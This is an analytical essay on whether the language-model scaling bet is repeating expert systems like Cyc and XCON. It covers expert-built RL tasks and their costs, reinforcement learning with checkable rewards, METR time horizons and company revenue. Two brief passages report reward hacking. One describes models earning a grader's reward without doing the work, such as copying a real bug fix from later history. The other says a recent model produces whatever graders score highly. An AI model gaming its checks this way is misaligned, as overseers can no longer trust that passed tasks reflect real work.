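Synthetic data works much better when a program can check it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, trained entirely on synthetic data. In these cases the check supplies information the model didn't have, namely which of its attempts succeeded. Developers now apply the same idea to language models by rewarding them for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. This requires far less text, but it does require many suitable problems.

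Villalobos and colleagues concluded that synthetic data, transfer from other kinds of data and more efficient training would probably let scaling continue after public text ran out. They dismissed paying people to write more text for pretraining. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies have instead hired far fewer people to write material for specific tasks.

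### What the experts write

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, and report that the developers buy tasks and environments. A task consists of a prompt and a grader, usually a program that scores the model's attempt. The task takes place in an environment, the software in which the model can act. If the environment is a copy of Excel, the prompt might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a correct one.

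Software engineers build the environments, and people from the relevant profession usually supply the tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design tasks, write expected solutions and decide what should earn a reward. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.) When no simple test can show whether an answer is good, these experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for marking it.

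Programming needs less of this work because programmers have already published suitable material. SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, was drawn from 450,000 proposed changes to public software. It includes a change only if at least one automatic test failed before it and passed afterwards, and if the change broke nothing that had worked. This and other filtering left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 per cent. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model. Programmers wrote those tests for their own purposes, just as people wrote web pages for theirs, but few other professions publish their work with a test that a computer can run.

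Tasks also stop being useful as models improve, so developers have to keep buying harder ones. If a model always fails or always passes a task, it can't learn from it, because no attempt is better than the others. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested discarding a task when the rate reaches around 70 per cent.

Writing a sound grader takes many attempts, because models find ways to earn the reward without doing the work. A model asked to fix a bug may look through the software's later history and copy the real fix. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Contractors may even use language models to write the tasks. In expert systems, too, people working between the expert and the machine did much of the labour.

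### What it costs

| Item | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Spending on environments that Anthropic discussed for one year | over $1 billion | Barber and Denain |

If the whole of that last sum went on tasks, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them.

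Developers can spend more on compute for a training task than on the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells tasks and uses this figure to argue against buying cheap ones, so it has an interest in a high estimate. However, figures for total spending also support the claim. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, far more than any reported budget for expert data.

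Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments by January 2026. Other firms find the experts, and one of the largest, Mercor, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of large AI models, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day. At that rate, Mercor pays its contractors as much in 50 days as Cyc cost in forty years.

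Mercor's chief executive expects demand for experts to grow as models improve. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and claimed that its network included more than five million experts. He wrote that professional work requires knowing how to do a task and how a particular company does it, and that models inherently have neither kind of knowledge. He has a commercial interest in this claim because Mercor sells that expertise, but critics of the language-model bet say much the same.

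### Expert systems again

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge called the hiring of experts "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Experts now record many examples of their reasoning for developers to train a model on, whereas they once turned their thinking into rules for a program. Millidge argued that people credit bigger models and cleverer algorithms for progress that comes from data chosen to match the tasks developers care about. He pointed to Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better.

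This made Millidge expect AGI somewhat later. He reasoned that if developers must prepare such careful examples, their models still lack the basic learning ability an AGI would need. Covering every human skill this way would also be extremely slow and expensive.

He based the argument on experience in the field and suggested an experiment to test it. Researchers could train a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each on data from 2022 and on data from 2025, using the same compute. If he is right about data, changing the data will affect performance much more than changing the design. But that result would not show that the new data improves skills one at a time. Better data could explain Qwen3's lead even if practice in mathematics and programming had made it better at many other things.

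Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes Millidge and considers why companies teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, this training is pointless, just as people don't need a special training phase for every program they might ever use. If they won't, AGI is not close. By AGI he means a system that could completely automate about 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs.

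One of his examples comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said this was a standard image-recognition problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why employers value people. A laboratory can't afford to build one training process for its own way of preparing slides and another for the next small task, but a person can learn each task from a little feedback and experience.

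Patel considers the objection that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers. But he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company, and he sees no efficient way for models to learn that part.

The purchases are weaker evidence of the companies' long-term expectations than Patel suggests. A company that expected its models to learn on the job in three years would still have customers who wanted better spreadsheets now. The purchases are good evidence that current models don't learn well enough on the job, but weak evidence of how long that will last. Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, and AGI to arrive within a decade or two.

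### Sutton's objection to built-in knowledge

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* gives a reason to worry about expert data even if it works. It describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods that used more computation for search and learning overtook those programs.

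By Sutton's account, language models fit both sides of this pattern, and hiring experts adds to the human knowledge they take in. A model that imitates an expert's worked answer learns what that person knows. Training a model on a problem whose solution can be checked automatically is closer to what Sutton favours, because the model has to find its own solution and may find a better one than the expert's. But a person still chose the problem and decided what counts as success, so this falls short of the learning from experience that he wants.

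The older methods depended on human knowledge, but they lost only when a rival made better use of computation. No such rival has yet overtaken language models in general ability, so Sutton's pattern is a reason to expect one, but it doesn't show that language models have reached their limit.

### Could AI research remove the need for experts?

Patel also objects to a plan he attributes to people who expect AGI within five years. Under this plan, companies would use expert tasks to build an AI that excels at AI research, and many copies of it would then discover how to learn as efficiently as people do. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. This second point is weaker,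 because the same companies also sell office assistants and so have another reason to teach that skill.

Forethought makes the best case for the plan. It expects the first AI that matches people at AI research to learn from examples less efficiently than a person, but to be faster and know more, and a company could run many copies of it. The AI would only need to find an algorithm that could learn every job, rather than learn them all itself.

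The essay distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. An efficient learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would therefore probably work on other jobs too. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would supply more than 300 years of experience per occupation.

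Forethought expects a shortage of human knowledge to slow such research. Current models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If an AI invented something equally important, no such collection would exist, and adding one technical paper to the training data would not be enough. The AI would have to write a large and varied set of examples itself. Companies would also find it harder to improve their data once it was better than anything the best human experts could produce. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the process took.

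The examples of learning algorithms that transfer are good ones, but this reply concedes a lot to Millidge and Patel. Forethought accepts that what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer only to a fairly limited extent. If that continues, companies may have to construct data for most parts of AI research before they can automate it. The plan therefore depends on expert data working well enough in one large and varied field, and then on a discovery that nobody has made. A new learning algorithm might also replace language models altogether, in which case scaling them would have led to AGI only by automating the research that produced it.

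### Whether an hour of expert work carries over

Pretraining removed the bottleneck for knowledge that people had already written down. For other knowledge, developers again depend on experts' time. How closely these experts resemble Cyc's staff depends on whether an hour of their work improves a model only at the task they worked on or at many others as well.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model needed 10,000 tasks to learn an occupation and that nothing it learned helped with any other. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. At $1,000 a task, 8 million tasks would cost $8 billion. By Mechanize's estimate, compute would add about $19 billion, roughly what OpenAI alone expected to spend on research compute in a single year. A company could therefore afford to teach a model each occupation separately.

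The total would be much higher if each workplace needed its own training. A million employers with 1,000 tasks each would require a billion training tasks, costing $1 trillion before compute. Whether training carries over from one company's accounts department to another's therefore matters more than whether it carries over from accounting to nursing. The biologist's slides are an example of this problem.

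The evidence on transfer from expert tasks is mostly opinion. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over to other abilities less well. A researcher at another company wanted tasks that draw on common skills. Hernandez and colleagues found that learning from English text helped models with Python, but they studied pretraining and measured loss.

A developer could measure transfer directly by training one copy of a model on expert tasks from some occupations and companies and leaving another copy unchanged. Both copies would then attempt new tasks, some from the occupations used in training and some from occupations and companies left out of it. Comparing the trained copy's gains on the two sets would show how much of the improvement transfers. Outsiders can't easily run this test on the leading models because they don't know what else the developers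 trained them on.

Developers could also answer the question over time by publishing how many new tasks they have to buy for a model to reach a given standard in each occupation they add. Lenat's team planned a similar measurement for Cyc, counting the new concepts that each encyclopedia article required. If the hundredth occupation needs far fewer tasks than the tenth, models are learning something general from the experts, but if it needs just as many, the companies are repeating Lenat's method with a much larger budget.

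## From o1 to GPT-6 Astra: gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

AI companies buy tasks from experts because training on such tasks has produced much of their models' recent progress. In 2020, Gwern described a different bet, that larger networks trained on more data would become generally capable without much else. The gains in OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and from writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. The leading models since then, up to GPT-6 Astra, use both methods. So if the scaling bet is now succeeding, it may differ from the one its backers first made.

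### Learning from marked attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems that a program can mark, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe a small but typical case. They took a pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and trained it on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each training step went as follows:

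1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, using up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.
2. A program compared each final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. The program subtracted the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts were right, the average was 0.25, so each right attempt scored +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (The usual method also rescales these scores.)
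4. It adjusted the model's parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more probable and those in the other attempts less probable.

After 200 steps, the model had made about 1.6 million attempts. Nobody had shown it a worked solution, so it could find methods that a human teacher would not have chosen.

But each attempt teaches the model very little. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas in pretraining the model can learn something from every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that the longest chains of reasoning yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. An untrained network would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding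 Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

Longer reasoning helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, about two operations per parameter. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering can use about 10,000 times as much compute on a problem as one that replies with a single token. It can also store intermediate results in the text, correct mistakes and try other methods. Reinforcement learning strengthens these behaviors when they lead to more correct answers. Ord found that most of the improvement from the first base models to the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, and less from better reasoning at a given length.

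### What more reinforcement learning buys

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* charts o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and shows it rising steadily with both training compute and thinking time. But both charts have logarithmic horizontal axes, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that steady gains on such an axis require exponentially more compute.

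In the preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He then made a rougher estimate, which Patel has quoted, of how much more reinforcement learning would match the jump from one GPT model to the next. Each of those jumps used about 100 times as much pretraining compute, and other researchers had estimated that about 1,000 times as much thinking gives a similar gain. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking, Ord's estimate is a millionfold increase (1,000²).

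Companies could afford the first increases in reinforcement learning compute because they had started with so little. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* noted that if this compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon reach companies' total training compute. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes ten years.

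Ord chained together estimates from different settings to get his figure, which he called an educated guess. He also treated thinking and training as interchangeable. But if a model stops benefiting from extra thinking at some level of difficulty, and reinforcement learning raises that level, no amount of extra thinking can replace the training.

There are now published formulas for these returns, which Patel found lacking when he interviewed Amodei. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fitted their results better than a power law:

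R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, B sets how sharply the curve rises, and M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. Suppose R₀ is 20 per cent, A is 60 per cent, B is 1 and M is 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip).

| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 24% |
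| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 60% |

The third tenfold increase adds only about 3 points. This formula is less encouraging than a power law, but the ceiling applies to one model and one training method, so a company that reaches it can try a bigger model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that a larger model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute matched and then passed one with 8 billion parameters.

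The ceiling is hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 steps of their training, and the two were often almost indistinguishable. Over another 150 steps, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. The extra steps took total compute to only about twice the amount used for the fit, a far smaller extrapolation than OpenAI made when it forecast GPT-4's loss. Defenders of the bet therefore can't yet claim the kind of measured returns for reinforcement learning that made pretraining look safe.

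### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Imagine a test with two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves one 10 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. Afterwards, it solves the easier one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other.

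| Attempts per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning were far better than their base models on the first attempt, but that the base models could solve more problems if they had enough tries. This held in several families of models. They concluded that the base models were already capable of all the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

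Cheng and colleagues later saw the same narrowing on most mathematics tests, but not on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. Training on mathematics raised the success rate on BoxNet from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7 per cent of the trained model's responses followed a strategy that was absent from 16 attempts by the base model at the same question. These strategies weren't necessarily new, because a base model that uses a strategy 2 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of not using it in 16 attempts.

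Shen and colleagues trained small models to play chess, where a program can check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves that the model was already likely to make. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to extend the range of problems a model can solve more reliably, by giving it a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond its limit and then applying reinforcement learning. This raised scores both when the model had one attempt at each problem and when it had 256. But the teacher supplied the new methods, so the result is weak evidence that a model can get past its limits on its own.

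Yue and colleagues' finding is probably right for many short problems, but it matters less for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will finish the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95 per cent per step, it will finish 36 per cent of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do a task that was impractical before.

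It is less certain whether this training carries over to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on identical mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen3's training improved its coding without improving everything else. These experiments were small, but they give some support to the view that companies will have to buy training tasks for one occupation after another.

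### The doubts of 2025 and the results that followed

In February 2025, Marcus wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. In the survey published that March, most researchers doubted that scaling current approaches would produce it. In November, Sutskever told Patel that the age of scaling was over.

Three measures show large gains after these statements, which could have been read as signs that progress would soon slow down.

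| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 142 (o1, December 2024) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times people on a range of mostly software tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The two scores come from slightly different sets, because Epoch AI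 corrected the problems in between. On Epoch AI's general index, the best score rose by about 16 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, and by about 25 in the next 21 months.

None of this disproves what Marcus, Sutskever or the surveyed researchers claimed. Marcus and Sutskever doubted that scale alone would be enough, and the later gains came from models that also used reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The survey was about AGI, and Astra's test scores don't establish that it is AGI. But these doubts gave no indication of how quickly the additions would work.

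*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicted more specifically that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), though the forecast also covers 2027. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, even with much longer tasks in the test.

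### What the measurements leave out

Estimates of AI time horizons depend on several doubtful steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress just after GPT-4, whose horizon was a few minutes, less impressive, and the later progress from half an hour to many hours more impressive.

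ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR estimates the time people need to complete its tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

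Choosing different tasks matters more than refining the statistics. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can grade it quickly.

Companies' records of their own work show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

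In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such records that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because an expert in a field often works much faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times it uses. Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of a job that a model can take over. His claim that progress is much slower at work than on benchmarks is less secure. It covers only June to October and a demanding success rate, and OpenAI's figures for longer tasks at least doubled between March and October.

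Users of the latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra (released by OpenAI in November 2026), have noticed the same unevenness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes it as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wants, and as good at producing what an automatic grader will score highly, whether or not that is useful. This is one writer's summary of mostly negative reactions, but it is what one would expect from a method that rewards whatever passes a check.

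### Whether it is still the same bet

Marcus credits much of the recent progress to tools and symbolic parts that developers have added to language models, such as programs that run the code a model writes. He thinks scaling stalled and companies rescued their products with the kind of hybrid system he had long recommended. He can also point to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the program that checks an answer or tests code is itself symbolic.

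Proponents of scaling answer that these additions work only on top of large pretrained models. The best evidence for this comes from Shen and colleagues, who pretrained chess models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied different amounts of reinforcement learning. A model's loss after pretraining predicted how well it would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had trained on more games also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. However, as total compute grew, the optimal share to spend on reinforcement learning also grew, from 5 to 32 per cent for models with 20 million parameters.

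These models are much smaller than GPT-6 Astra, so the exact shares may not hold for it. The general result fits the claim of scale with additions. It is harder to reconcile with Marcus's reading, because a symbolic checker alone can't explain why the same training works so much better on a better-pretrained model. The result doesn't support the scale-alone claim, which the leading companies no longer rely on. Pretraining has also kept improving. Thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published a record of its base models' perplexity (a measure that falls as loss falls) and proposed using it to track progress.

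Something other than extra compute also appears to be speeding up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

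If that is right, the bet is changing again, from using more compute to get better models to having models improve the methods. But the estimate uses tests with easily checked answers, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". The public models are little help in checking it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, without Anthropic's unreleased models, the trend could look like a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace.

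### Comparison with Cyc's revisions

Lenat also revised his bet when the original plan fell short, but his changes to Cyc were never tested on a public benchmark. Outside organisations have tested the revised language-model bet. Within two years of o1, models had nearly completed a set of FrontierMath problems that almost all models had failed in mid-2025, and ARC Prize had measured large gains on games it kept private. Neither ARC Prize nor the organisation behind FrontierMath builds the models it tests. However, OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, and developers can train on similar problems, so these results are less independent than they might be.

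New discoveries would be stronger evidence than test scores, because a model cannot have already seen the answers. Thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic has cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Mathematicians would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and that the proof assumes nothing extra, and a newsletter is weak support for such a major claim. If the proof holds up, it will settle a problem that has been open for more than 160 years. But in mathematics a program can check whether the model has succeeded, so the proof will be little evidence of how well the same methods would work for choosing a research direction or designing an evaluation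 that METR's staff would use.

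## XCON and ChatGPT as businesses: what commercial success shows

Customers now pay tens of billions of dollars a year for ChatGPT, Claude and other products built on language models. Supporters of the scaling bet often cite this revenue as a sign that it is succeeding, but expert systems made money too. The best-known commercial one, XCON, planned the assembly of computers for the American manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC claimed that XCON saved it about $40 million a year, yet the program never became able to do another job.

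### A profitable program with one job

DEC let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most orders were unique. A typical VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, chosen from roughly 400. Some orders included incompatible parts, and others lacked essential ones. Employees called technical editors checked each order and wrote assembly instructions. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that this work had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed.

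John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978. He called his program R1, and DEC renamed it XCON. McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), prints one of its rules, which in shortened form is:

```
IF    the program is putting modules into backplanes
AND   the next module is a terminal multiplexer
AND   that module has no panel space yet
AND   a suitable backplane has enough free slots
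THEN  check the panel space for a multiplexer
```

(A backplane is a board with slots that modules plug into.)

XCON took about 1,000 steps to configure one computer, with an average of three possible choices at each. That makes 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible paths, far too many for any program to try. XCON could avoid this search because the components can be placed in an order that never requires undoing a choice. With enough rules, it could recognise the right next step. Proving a theorem, by contrast, usually means following many lines of reasoning that lead nowhere.

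In late 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began using it regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. It saved an estimated $25 million to $40 million a year. The higher figure is DEC's own and depends on what mistakes would otherwise have cost, but even savings of $25 million a year probably repaid the millions DEC spent on the program.

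### Keeping the rules up to date

| Date | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

When McDermott demonstrated the first version of XCON, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. The rule base then tripled in five months, because special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. The rewrite removed a third of the rules by cutting repetition and replacing specific rules with more general ones, so the number of rules was as poor a guide to XCON's ability as the number of assertions was to Cyc's.

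XCON's rule base grew as DEC extended it to more computers and new components. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed well, but changing it was getting harder, so DEC created a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

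None of this work helped much with related jobs. DEC had separate expert systems to help salespeople choose components (XSEL) and to help prepare the customer's premises (XSITE). Carnegie Mellon designed XSEL, and DEC then had to train new people to maintain it because XCON's maintainers had no time.

XCON's success also depended on a lucky choice of task. McDermott nearly started with DEC's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how to combine them. He thought DEC would probably never have adopted the program if he had. XCON was valuable because DEC had thousands of similar orders and mistakes were expensive, but neither fact is evidence of how far its method could extend.

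XCON's commercial success encouraged other companies, and Polit dates the wider corporate interest in expert systems to around 1982. Senator lists IBM, General Electric and General Motors among the firms that built systems for internal use. Specialist companies, including Teknowledge and Intellicorp, sold "shells". A shell was the general part of an expert system, an inference engine without any knowledge, and could work in any field. Shells were not a viable product because customers wanted systems already filled with knowledge of their own business, since acquiring that knowledge was the main cost. None of the four best-known shell companies exists today.

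### Money and general ability

A method can make money without moving towards general ability, and it can move towards general ability for decades while making very little.

| Case | Did it make money? | Did it move towards general ability? |
|---|---|---|
| XCON | Yes, through savings | No |
| Cyc | Enough to keep Cycorp in business | No public sign of it |
| IBM's Watson after *Jeopardy!* | Apparently not in medicine | Little |
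| Neural networks, 1969 to 2012 | Little | Yes, slowly |
| Language models | Large revenue, uncertain profit | Yes, but not as far as AGI |

Cycorp lived for decades on contracts with companies and government agencies, although Cyc never began to teach itself.

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, answering questions on a wide range of subjects. IBM then adapted it for businesses, especially hospitals, where specialists had to prepare it for each new use. A University of Texas audit found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent about $62 million on a Watson project that was not in clinical use. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business. IBM didn't publish separate accounts for Watson, so outsiders can't tell what it earned overall.

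Neural networks had the opposite history to XCON's. Senator recalls that AI researchers largely abandoned perceptrons, an early type, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that they couldn't compute XOR. This function equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A simple perceptron multiplies the inputs by weights a and b, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. To compute XOR, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

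```
inputs 0, 0  →  0     requires  0 ≤ t
inputs 1, 0  →  1     requires  a > t
inputs 0, 1  →  1     requires  b > t
inputs 1, 1  →  0     requires  a + b ≤ t
```

The middle two conditions make a + b greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. But a network with one more layer computes XOR easily. The proof was correct about one design, but many researchers gave up on a whole family of methods that later produced language models.

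Research funders made a similar misjudgment about speech recognition. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) describes a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 1971 at $3 million a year. Its advisers set a goal of recognising continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The HARPY system came close to the goal and may have exceeded it, but DARPA hadn't decided in advance how to test performance. Some of DARPA's managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled a planned second phase. IBM and other companies continued the research, which contributed to later successful recognisers.

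These cases show that neither profit nor progress guarantees the other, but they are hand-picked, so they can't show how often the two go together. Money also has a more direct effect on language models than it had on expert systems. Revenue from a language model helps pay for the next training run, while spending all of DEC's savings on XCON would only have added more rules about computers.

### What the companies earn

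OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). That figure is uncertain because press reports less than seven weeks earlier had put the total at a little over $40 billion.

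Press reports put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It was above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to one source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026).

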